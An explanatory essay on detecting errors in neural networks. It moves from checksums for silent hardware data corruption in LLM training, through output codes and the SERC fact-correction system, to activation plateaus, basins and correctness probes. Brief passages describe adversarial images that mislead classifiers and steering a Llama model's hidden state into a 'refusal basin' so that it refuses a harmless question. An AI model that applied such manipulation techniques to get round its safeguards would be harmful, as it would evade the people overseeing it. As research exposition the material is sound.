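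Manufacturing defects, ageing or radiation sometimes cause chips to return wrong results without any sign of failure, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and from Google, which estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was in training.

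A checksum for such faults cannot demand exact equality, because computers round. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Cw and A(Bw) combine the same quantities in a different order, so they differ slightly even on sound hardware. Ma and colleagues therefore raised an alarm only if some entry of Cw − A(Bw) was larger in size than

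k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖.

Here k is the number of products summed in each entry of C, u is the relative rounding error of the number format, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. The derivation assumes that k × u is at most 0.01. When k = 4,096, k × u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. When Ma and colleagues ran the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines, so they used 32-bit numbers for their main test.

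They ran that test on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for corrupting data. They first measured the damage by training the same model on each of 15 such machines and on a healthy one, then comparing the results. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the numbers output by the attention layers were wrong. Three machines made no errors in that experiment, and on others the errors came in bursts. The errors changed the gradients, which tell the training program how to adjust the weights, by at most 5.1%. During training from scratch, the errors hardly changed the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text), although the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. Training a finished model further on question answering was riskier. On one machine the loss jumped near the end of a run, and the model got every test question wrong.

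Ma and colleagues attached the checksum to every linear layer, but it raised frequent alarms on only one of these machines. They suggest that the errors may have been smaller than the tolerance or may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The extra work of checking may also have reduced the load on the chips, which would have led to fewer faults. If so, the lack of alarms was partly due to a lack of errors, and the experiment doesn't show what fraction of errors the checksum missed. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputation may be the best way to detect such faults, for example by using a spare copy of the model to repeat the work of one group of chips at a time and comparing the gradients.

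### One check for an attention layer

Attention layers are harder to check than single multiplications. For each token, the layer scores how relevant other tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average lists of numbers called values. The second step, softmax, is the same exponentiation and division that turns logits into probabilities. As with ReLU, a sum taken before this step can't be used to check the numbers after it.

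*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes Flash-ABFT, a circuit design that uses one check for the whole attention layer. The layer computes a weighted average of lists of values. Flash-ABFT attaches to each list its sum, and averages the sums with the same weights. Suppose the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the lists are (2, 4) and (6, 8). The output is (3, 5), which adds up to 8. The attached sums are 6 and 14, and their weighted average is also 8. If a fault changes the output to (3, 7), it adds up to 10, which doesn't match the 8 from the attached sums.

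Titopoulos and colleagues flipped one random bit in each of 10,000 simulated runs, for layers from four language models. They report that the check detected between 96.9% and 98.9% of the faults and missed 0.3% to 0.5%. The rest hit the checking circuit and caused false alarms. The check adds 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use, not counting memory. The averages over two versions of the chip were 4.55% for area and 1.53% for energy.

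The detection rates are hard to reconcile with the algorithm, because the output and the check share the same weights. If a fault changes both weights to 0.5, the output becomes (4, 6), which is wrong, but its sum and the check value are both 10, so the check misses the error. The injected faults included flips in the stored queries, from which the chip computes these weights, so one would expect more misses than Titopoulos and colleagues report.

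### Faults that later layers absorb

Many hardware faults never affect the answer. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three language models on 13 sets of tasks, and average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. In one test they fixed the kind of fault and varied its depth in a model with 32 blocks of layers. Accuracy was 85.2% without faults, 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. They infer that faults near the end do more harm because fewer layers remain to dampen them.

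The damage also depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format these models used, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives 32,768. On one set of yes-or-no questions, flips of that exponent bit lowered accuracy to 62.8%, while flips elsewhere left it above 80%. The number of flipped bits, which minimum distance counts, is therefore a poor guide to harm inside a network. A checksum with a tolerance is a better guide because it measures the size of an error.

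In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that depth had the opposite effect, with errors in earlier layers doing slightly more harm. But they injected errors at a given rate throughout a block while the model was processing the prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues flipped one bit while the model was producing its first token. Errors in early layers may do more harm when there are more of them, or when the model stores the damaged results and reuses them.

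Both groups found the same weak spot, the multiplication that shortens a long list of numbers to its normal length at the end of each block. Huang and colleagues blame the shortening, which concentrates errors. Xie and colleagues blame the normalisation step that follows, which rescales the whole list by its average and spread, so one huge entry distorts all the others. The evidence from Xie and colleagues favours normalisation, because they found that another multiplication that feeds into it is just as fragile, even though it doesn't shorten the list.

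Such findings allow protection with less computation. Huang and colleagues put checksums only on multiplications that don't lengthen a list, which make up 31% to 32% of the matrix work. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. They estimated the saving by counting arithmetic operations, so it may be smaller on a chip that spends much of its time waiting for memory.

They also tried having the model produce its first token twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.4%.

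Xie and colleagues kept the checksums but changed what triggers a correction. Their circuit estimates the size and frequency of the errors, and recomputes only when the combination is likely to matter. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use. In their main test, hardware errors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The design used up to 35.8% less energy than earlier methods, because the chip could run at a lower voltage and tolerate the harmless errors that result.

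### A bound on the size of each entry

A simpler test checks whether any entry of C is too large. No entry can exceed the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B, where the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. This limit is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, save memory by using only the longest row and the longest column. In the earlier example these are (3, 4), with length 5, and (6, 8), with length 10, so no entry of C can exceed 50. The test would catch a fault that turned 43 into 50,000, but it misses the one that turned 43 into 47, which the checksum exposed.

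Though crude, the bound detected about 99% as many faults as a recent checksum method in the linear layers of four ordinary language models, with 87% less checking overhead. It slowed the models by less than 5%, compared with 6% to 13% for the checksum. Neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs, but both missed some faults that changed the text. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the checksum's tolerance may have been about as loose as the bound.

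The bound did much worse on a mixture-of-experts model, where it detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum. Such a model uses only some of its parts for each token. A small layer called the router chooses the parts, and even a slight error in its scores can change the choice.

Both methods check one multiplication at a time. An error too small for either to detect can enter the stored results that the model reuses for later tokens, and then change the text. When Altenbernd and colleagues made the model recompute those results at every step, fewer undetected faults changed the text.

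### When sound hardware computes a false answer

All these methods test whether C equals AB for the A and B the chip receives. If the weights in B lead a model to wrongly date the Battle of Hastings to 1067, a chip that works properly will produce that answer and every checksum will pass.

Checksums can't detect a hardware error once it has become part of the weights. The model that got every test question wrong failed because of a faulty machine. If it were run on a working machine with checksums on every layer, A(Bw) would be computed from the damaged matrix B, so the checks would pass and the answers would still be wrong.

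### Codewords for answers

Error-correcting output codes add redundancy to the answer itself, so they can catch some mistakes that a classifier makes even when its hardware works correctly. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced them in the 1990s for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Each class gets a codeword, which is a string of bits, and a separate binary classifier predicts each bit. The system then picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted string.

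Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, give a small code for three classes. If the classes were cat, dog and ship, its four bits would answer these questions:

| Class | Animal? | Dog? | Cat? | Not a cat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the input is a photo of a cat and only the third classifier gets it wrong. The predicted string is 1000, which is not a codeword, so at least one classifier made a mistake. The string is at distance 1 from the codeword for cat and at distance 2 from the other two, so the system still answers correctly. The distance to the nearest codeword can also serve as a warning, since it is zero when the classifiers' outputs form a codeword.

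But the third and fourth questions are really the same. A photo that misleads one of these classifiers will probably mislead the other, producing the string 1001. This string is at distance 2 from cat but only 1 from both dog and ship, so the answer will be wrong. The warning is no stronger than before, because the nearest codeword is still at distance 1.

Independence matters just as much in larger codes. Suppose 16 classifiers use a code with minimum distance 8, which corrects up to three mistakes and detects up to seven, and each classifier is wrong on 5% of images. If they fail independently, four or more are wrong on about 0.7% of images, and eight or more on about one image in three million. If they always fail on the same images, all 16 are wrong on 5% of images, even though the code's distance is the same.

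Images altered slightly to mislead a classifier are a severe test of whether the classifiers in an output code make independent errors. Philippon and Gagné (2023) recount in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that an early design reportedly classified 57.4% of such images correctly, but that a more thorough evaluation brought the figure below 5%. That design saved computation by letting groups of four classifiers share most of their layers. In their own experiments with 16 classifiers, those that shared layers kept 1.4% accuracy in the hardest test of one type, while fully separate classifiers kept 26.4% and ordinary networks without a code fell to almost zero. On unaltered images, the separate classifiers were less accurate than a group of 16 ordinary networks, at 85.8% compared with 90.9%.

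Longer codewords did not help. A 64-bit code with minimum distance 32 can correct 15 mistakes, five times as many as the 16-bit code, yet its accuracy in the same type of test was 23.6%. Philippon and Gagné think this is because the questions in the longer code were more alike. They also counted how many classifiers each altered image misled. When classifiers shared layers, the count was most often the code's minimum distance, which is enough to turn one codeword into another. An output that exactly matches a wrong class's codeword is at distance zero from it, so the code gives no warning.

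Low confidence was also an unreliable warning of wrong answers. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues found in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020) that a network could mislabel misleading images with confidence similar to what it showed on ordinary images.

Later designs try to make the classifiers differ. Song and colleagues choose questions that divide the classes in ways as different as possible, which rules out pairs such as "Cat?" and "Not a cat?". They also train all the classifiers together with an added term that rewards diversity. They want the features one classifier extracts to be useless to the others, so that an image altered to mislead one will not mislead the rest. They report gains of up to 17.4 percentage points over the early design on misleading images.

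Philippon and Gagné trained each classifier separately, on images altered to mislead that classifier, and reached 41.6% accuracy on misleading test images. When they instead trained all the classifiers on images altered to mislead the whole group, accuracy was 34.2%. Accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same with both methods.

Diversity among the classifiers doesn't help when they all learn the same mistake from the data. If the training set labels foxes as cats, every classifier learns to give the cat's bit for a fox, and the output exactly matches the codeword for cat. Output codes also need a list of classes in advance, which an open-ended question to a language model does not have.

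### A text answer as a corrupted codeword

*SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that extends the idea to open-ended text. Kim and colleagues treat the ideal answer, free of false claims, as the codeword and the model's actual answer as a noisy version of it. They borrow their scheme from low-density parity-check codes, which use many checks that each cover only a few bits.

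SERC works in four steps:

1. It compares the subject of the model's answer with the subject of documents found by a web search. If they don't match, the model writes a new answer from the documents.
2. It splits each sentence into single facts, writes one search query per sentence, and summarises the evidence found.
3. A language model labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not found. Kim and colleagues call these labels the semantic syndrome.
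4. It corrects contradicted facts, deletes those it could not find, and writes new sentences from the remaining facts without looking at the old ones.

Kim and colleagues tested SERC on short biographies and measured the share of claims that a reference source supports. For a model with 8 billion weights, this share rose from 59.8% to 85.7%. Part of the gain came from deletion, since the average number of claims per biography fell from 23.9 to 18.5. But multiplying the averages suggests that the number of supported claims also rose, from about 14 to about 16, while the number of unsupported claims fell from nearly 10 to fewer than 3. For a model with 14 billion weights, the supported share rose from 48.5% to 81.5%.

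Most of SERC's improvement appears to come from the retrieved evidence. When Kim and colleagues switched off retrieval in a test on 20 biographies, the supported share was slightly lower than for the uncorrected answers, at 67.0% against 68.3% for the smaller model and 53.7% against 54.3% for the larger. These differences are too small to show that checking without evidence does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. No encoder has added redundancy to a model's answer, so "She was born in Vienna" and "She was born in Graz" are equally good sentences, and finding out which is true requires an outside source. SERC is therefore closer to comparing a message with a second copy from elsewhere than to verifying a checksum.

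Grouping the facts lets one search serve a whole sentence. For the smaller model, SERC used 39,492 tokens per biography, compared with 72,634 for a version that searched for each fact separately. SERC also scored 85.7%, compared with 70.0% for the other version, but this comparison may not be fair because SERC's figures match those from its main test, while the other version ran on the 20 biographies. For the larger model, the two versions scored almost the same.

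Hamming(7,4) and low-density codes both rely on overlapping parity checks. In Hamming(7,4), the pattern of passes and failures identifies the wrong bit. In SERC, each fact belongs to only one query, so the grouping cannot locate errors this way, and the system has to judge each fact individually against the evidence. SERC's labels also depend on what the fact says and what the search returns, whereas a true syndrome depends only on the error.

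Decoders for low-density codes repeatedly exchange information between bits and checks until the result settles. SERC has a loose counterpart, a single pass in which the language model adjusts facts that depend on a corrected one. In one example, the answer described the rugby player Josh Mansour as a cricketer with "fast bowling skills". After correcting the sport, SERC changed that phrase to "strong ball-carrying skills".

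Comparing subjects in the first step also seems to matter, though the evidence is a single case. When asked about Fernando da Costa Novaes, a Brazilian ornithologist, the model described a footballer. Without the first step, SERC corrected his profession but kept part of the football career, calling him an ornithologist and former attacking midfielder in the final text. Kim and colleagues compare this to a loss of synchronisation, in which a receiver decodes a signal with the wrong codebook.

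A second copy helps catch errors only if it does not share them, and web pages often repeat one another. If the search for the Battle of Hastings returns a page that also gives the wrong date, 1067, SERC labels the date as supported and leaves it in the answer.

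## Perturbation experiments: redundancy that networks learn without being told to

Training can also produce redundancy that no engineer designed. The main sign is that language models keep working when researchers disturb their hidden states. One explanation starts from how a network fits many concepts into a limited number of dimensions.

### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or its subject being female. In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and a hidden state is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and researchers suspect that language models represent far more features than their hidden states have dimensions. They could do so by using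 directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

Superposition causes interference between features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so a detector for one feature reads about 1.6% of full strength when an unrelated feature is present. If 100 features are present, their contributions to the reading for an absent feature typically add up to √100/64, or about 16%. One faint false reading does little harm, but a network that computes new features from such readings in every layer would accumulate errors. Hänni and colleagues (2024) therefore predicted that a network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference while preserving features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests this prediction.

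A small network shows how overlapping representations can still give clear answers. In a 2025 article for Red Hat, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit describe training a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to report whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. Each pair came to have its own set of neurons. Turning on inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, activated six of the neurons that count towards a yes. Turning on inputs 3 and 4, which do not form a pair, activated only two of those six, and neurons that count towards a no cancelled the remaining signal.

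### Pushing a hidden state

Researchers look for such suppression in a language model by pushing a hidden state in some direction and measuring how far a later hidden state moves. Small pushes have almost no effect, but beyond a certain size the effect rises steeply. The range where pushes have almost no effect is called an activation plateau.

In their main experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated hidden states at layer 2 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. They used rotation because it keeps the states' length constant. They took the angle at which the effect passed a set threshold as the edge of the plateau.

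A plateau by itself shows only that the model is robust. The theory more specifically predicts that the model should resist a push along a mixture of features more than an equally large push along a single feature, because interference is a faint mixture of many features. To find candidate feature directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" and averaged the differences between their hidden states. They then pushed along two of these directions at once, in varying proportions.

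Let x and y be the sizes of the push along the two directions, each measured in units of the push that breaks the plateau on its own. The researchers found that the edge of the plateau closely fits the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same total size as a single direction. With a larger p, the mixture has to be larger. For an even mixture of total size s, x and y both equal s/√2, which gives s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3, and it approaches 1.41 as p grows.

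| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits hidden states into parts | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
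| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The top three rows are candidate features and the bottom three are controls. The evidence is best for the matched prompts, since the interval for directions chosen for their effect overlaps the controls' intervals. For the matched prompts, p also stayed above 2 in five other models and fell steadily to about 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones.

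The effect is small for two features. The median p for matched prompts was 2.30, so an even mixture of two features needs a push only about 5% larger than a single feature does. If the same formula held for 100 features, an even mixture would need a push 35% larger, and interference is more like a mixture of 100 features than a mixture of two.

### Why p has to exceed 2

With p = 2, the effect of a push depends on a weighted sum of squares. Suppose unit pushes along three perpendicular features have effects of 4, 4 and 1. An even mixture of the first two has an effect of 4/2 + 4/2 = 4, so the model responds more to this mixture than to the third feature. If all three effects were equal, every mixture would have the same effect and no direction would stand out. A sum of squares also has at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it cannot single out the larger number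 of features that superposition requires. This limit does not apply when p is above 2.

It doesn't show that the model uses the extra room. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 matched-prompt directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, where that many would fit without any superposition. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

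They checked their method on an artificial network, designed by Dmitry Vaintrob, whose features they knew. The network has 1,024 neurons for between 4,096 and 16,384 features. Each input has two features switched on, plus random noise, and the network has to return the input without the noise. Each neuron applies tanh³, which turns an input of 1 into about 0.44 but an input of 0.1 into about 0.001, so faint interference nearly vanishes.

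Along the true features of this network, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions that overlapped with them by only about 0.8, it was 2.3 to 2.6, close to the figures for language models. The matched prompts probably capture a language model's features imperfectly, so p along its true features may be well above 2.3. But Vaintrob chose tanh³, so while the network supports the measurement method, it isn't evidence that training produces such a mechanism.

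Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge other explanations of the plateaus, such as a general robustness unrelated to features. Even if their own explanation is right, the mechanism offers little help against false answers, because it damps only what looks like interference and not what looks like a feature. A model that dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067 presumably represents 1067 in the same way as any other year, so the mechanism would preserve the wrong date.

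### Basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the wider surroundings of hidden states in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with about 8 billion weights. They drew a circle through a hidden state, centred on zero so that all its points have the same length, and passed every point through one or more layers. In some regions of the circle, which they call basins, neighbouring points came out much closer together than elsewhere, so disturbances there shrink relative to those in other regions.

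One experiment compared hidden states from real text with artificial ones. The artificial states that were hardest to distinguish from real ones were random draws from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations. Real states usually grew moderately in length as they passed through a layer, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, a threshold on this growth separated the two with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997. At the last layers tested in Llama and Qwen, the threshold did little better than guessing.

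A ridge, where the layers stretch distances, usually separated two real states, whereas artificial states tended to share one basin. Ridge height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial states at one layer, the growth of these states gradually approached that of real states over the following layers, which suggests that the model was moving them towards more normal regions.

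The growth test resembles a parity check in that it applies the same rule to every state and flags those that real text would not produce. But real text also produces the states the model reaches while giving wrong answers. Finlayson and colleagues did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so their high AUROCs do not measure how well the test distinguishes the two.

In other experiments, they pushed a state into a different basin, which in coding terms turns one codeword into another. They asked a Llama model "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed the hidden state for the first token of its response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and its later hidden states fell into the refusal basin without further pushes.

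They also used basins to make a model switch from English to Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of web text, a push of fixed, pre-tuned size made Chinese the model's top choice for the next token 74.8% of the time. Adjusting each push to land at the bottom of the neighbouring basin raised this to 77.9%, and the best possible size for each token would have given 82.4%. The basins therefore have some influence on what the model writes, but the gain over a well-tuned push is modest.

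### Repeated work in modular addition

In networks that do simple arithmetic, researchers can identify the redundant computation itself. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder on division by n. With n = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. The neurons learn waves, and a group of neurons with frequency f gives each candidate answer k a score proportional to

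cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n).

The correct answer always gets the highest score, but one frequency gives it only a narrow lead. With n = 7 and f = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Adding the scores for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives 3 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every other answer. McCracken and colleagues showed that for large n, a number of frequencies that grows with the logarithm of n is enough for a clear lead.

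Networks with more layers learned fewer frequencies but gave the correct answer a larger lead over the others. McCracken and colleagues attribute the larger lead to second-layer neurons that repeat the first layer's computation, adding support for the same answer. They interpret this repetition as an error-correcting code.

The evidence for that reading is thin. A repetition code works because noise damages each copy separately, but the second layer gets its input from the first and may reproduce its errors. Repetition also strengthens the network's preferred answer, whether it is right or wrong. If repetition doubles a logit margin from 2 to 4, the probability of that answer in a two-way choice rises from 88% to 98%. McCracken and colleagues found that one network's loss stayed stable when they randomly rescaled the weights of a group of neurons, typically by around 20%. This shows that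 the network tolerates noise, but not that the repeated layer is the reason. A direct test would be to damage the first layer and check whether the second corrects the resulting errors.

### Codes in the brain

Redundancy corrects errors only if the codewords are far apart, and in the brain they often are not. In *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (2012), Curto, Itskov and colleagues studied neurons that each fire when a stimulus falls within a certain range, called the neuron's receptive field. Place cells, for instance, fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Because the fields overlap, each location activates a set of neurons, which can be written as a string of 0s and 1s.

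Curto and colleagues simulated codes with 75 such neurons, flipped bits at random, and applied the best possible decoder. It recovered the right codeword less than 80% of the time at every noise level they report. Random codes with the same length, number of codewords, and share of 1s did far better and were nearly perfect at low noise. The neural codes did worse because a small movement usually takes the animal into or out of just one field, so the nearest other codeword is typically one flip away and a single error can go undetected.

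The receptive-field codes performed as well as random codes once Curto and colleagues also counted near misses as correct. For a one-dimensional stimulus such as the angle of a line, a tolerance of about 5% of the range was enough. Errors in receptive-field codes usually lead to a similar stimulus, while errors in a random code can lead anywhere. A network that represents similar things by similar states would face the same trade-off. If the states for 1066 and 1067 are close together, a small error changes the answer only slightly but is hard to detect.

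Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, seem to be better at correcting errors, according to work by Sreenivasan and Fiete that Curto and colleagues cite. Groups of these cells have different spacings, and a simplified example with whole numbers shows why that helps. Suppose the spacings are 3, 4 and 5, and each group gives the remainder when the animal's position is divided by that group's spacing. On a track with positions 0 to 11, the remainders for 3 and 4 are enough to identify the position, so the third serves as a check. Position 7 gives remainders 1, 3 and 2. If noise changes the 2 to a 3, the remainders match position 43, which is not on the track, so the error can be detected.

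The brain also repeats each grid pattern 1,000 to 10,000 times, according to *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022). Averaging 1,000 copies with independent noise makes the noise about 32 times smaller.

Noise may encourage such codes to develop. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023), error-correcting codes typically emerged in simulated networks that evolved to compute simple logical functions under noise.

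### Correction without detection

A decoder for Hamming(7,4) computes a syndrome before it flips a bit, so it can report an error as well as repair it. A basin can shrink an error without any such step. If each layer halves the distance to the centre of the basin, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, and soon there is hardly any trace of the error. Later layers can also damp hardware faults without leaving any record of them. The centre of the basin doesn't have to correspond to a correct answer, either.

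Models can detect disturbances to their hidden states, however. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers gave models two copies of a sentence and disturbed the hidden states of only one, and the models could identify which. But the researchers introduced that disturbance from outside, and a model repeating a false date it has learned has no such disturbance to detect.

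Wrong answers may be more stable than right ones. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion weights. Twenty-seven prompts produced both right and wrong answers at least twice. For eight of these, Akarlar used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. Inserting a hidden state from a wrong run made a right run wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer, while inserting one from a right run corrected a wrong run in at most 33.3%.

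This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because wrong answers were common anyway. Fresh samples for the same prompts were right only 10.4% of the time. The control patches all went into wrong runs, so the study doesn't show how often a right run would go wrong after a patch from another right run. The results were also noisy, with 24 trials per condition. The same rescue at layer 20 succeeded in 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3% of trials in different parts of the study.

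*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) found that the separation between factual and hallucinated states depends on the task. The separation could be fairly clear for questions with a single short answer, but the states often overlapped for questions about common misconceptions, where a model may have firmly learned the false answer.

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's internal representation of a fact changes when the fact is elicited in different ways. Across 16 models, stability varied widely even among facts that the models got right. A given model was generally more accurate on its more stable facts when asked about them in new ways.

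Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, came closer to using pushes as an error detector. For each token of an answer, they pushed the last hidden state in the direction that most rapidly lowers that token's probability, in five steps of increasing size. They recorded how the model's predictions changed, including how large a push it took for another token to overtake the original. A small classifier used these measurements to predict whether the answer was correct. On exam questions put to four models, its AUROC averaged about 0.06 higher than the best earlier method's.

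No layers remain after the last hidden state to correct the push, so the method does not measure a plateau. The logits are weighted sums of that state's entries, so the push needed to change the top token depends heavily on the logit margin. If the margin is 1.5 and each unit of push reduces it by 0.5, the top token changes at 3 units. The classifier also received the original probabilities and margins, so its success doesn't show how much the pushes added. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) likewise defines a safety margin for the last hidden state, as the distance that state can move before the predictions change too much.

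A brief literature search found no study testing whether distance to the edge of a plateau in an early layer predicts wrong answers. When a model guesses a birthday, its activations might well lie near an edge, because many dates compete. But if the model has learned a false date, its activations could lie as far from any edge as they would for a true one.

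## Probing studies: reading correctness from hidden states

A model may have as much confidence in a false date as in a true one and still represent the two differently. Researchers use probes to look for such differences. Training a probe requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers, but no theory of how the difference arises.

### How to fit a probe

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried to predict whether a model with 4 billion weights would solve a programming task before it had written any code. The steps are typical of probing studies:

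1. *Collect answers.* The model wrote one program for each of 444 tasks.
2. *Label them.* Di Cicco ran the tests that came with each task. 178 programs passed and 266 failed.
3. *Choose a hidden state.* Di Cicco took the state at the last token of the prompt, from one of the model's last eight layers. It has 2,560 entries.
4. *Fit a classifier.* Logistic regression gives each state h a probability of success, 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h is a weighted sum of the entries. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels. To keep the probe from merely memorising the training labels, Di Cicco first compressed the states and penalised large weights.
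5. *Score it on unseen questions.* Di Cicco fitted the probe on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the other 20%, for 50 random splits. Only the training tasks decided which layer to use, because picking the layer with the best test result would inflate the score.

The average AUROC was 0.881. Some of this could come from prompt length, which on its own predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore estimated how each entry of the hidden state depends on prompt length and subtracted that part. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. The 95% interval of ±0.008 around 0.881 reflects variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of tasks, a standard formula gives an interval of about ±0.035.

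Prompt length is only one sign of difficulty, though. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a probe could also do well by recognising hard ones in some other way. The probe reads the hidden state before the model writes the program. It can forecast success on a task, but it can't check a particular answer, because every program the model might write for that task gets the same score.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

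Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already tried to separate a question's general difficulty from a particular model's ability to answer it. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained models to predict the share that would be right. They added an output for this prediction and adjusted all of the model's weights, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. On new trivia questions, their largest model separated those it could usually answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864.

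They then compared two models of equal size that had learned from different text. Only model A answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and only model B answered another 826. The models' average predictions of success were:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave the higher average prediction to its own set of questions. If the predictions measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the higher average to the same set. But the gap is only about six percentage points, so much of the signal may still reflect difficulty.

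The predictions also changed when the prompt included evidence, although the training questions had included none. The largest model predicted an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame preceded the question.

### The tokens of the answer

Checking a particular answer requires a hidden state from after at least part of that answer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used hidden states from complete sentences. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, making most of the false ones by swapping entries in a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network to classify statements on five topics as true or false from their hidden states, then tested it on the sixth.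 Average accuracy was 71% for the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2.

For OPT-6.7b, the classifier was most accurate using the 20th of 32 layers, while the last layer gave 64% accuracy. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence representations from BERT, an older model, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a sentence was true. The models under test did not generate most of these sentences, so the accuracy figures may not hold for false claims that a model has itself learned.

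Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, worked with the models' own answers to questions from ten datasets. They found that the choice of token matters a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", and changing the other words would not make the answer wrong. For one model with 7 billion weights, Mistral-7b-instruct, probes at different tokens had these AUROCs:

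| Position of the hidden state | Trivia | Resolving pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The correctness signal was fairly strong before the model began to answer and faded as the response went on, but it peaked at the exact answer. Using this signal requires first finding the exact answer in the response, which Orgad and colleagues did with a language model.

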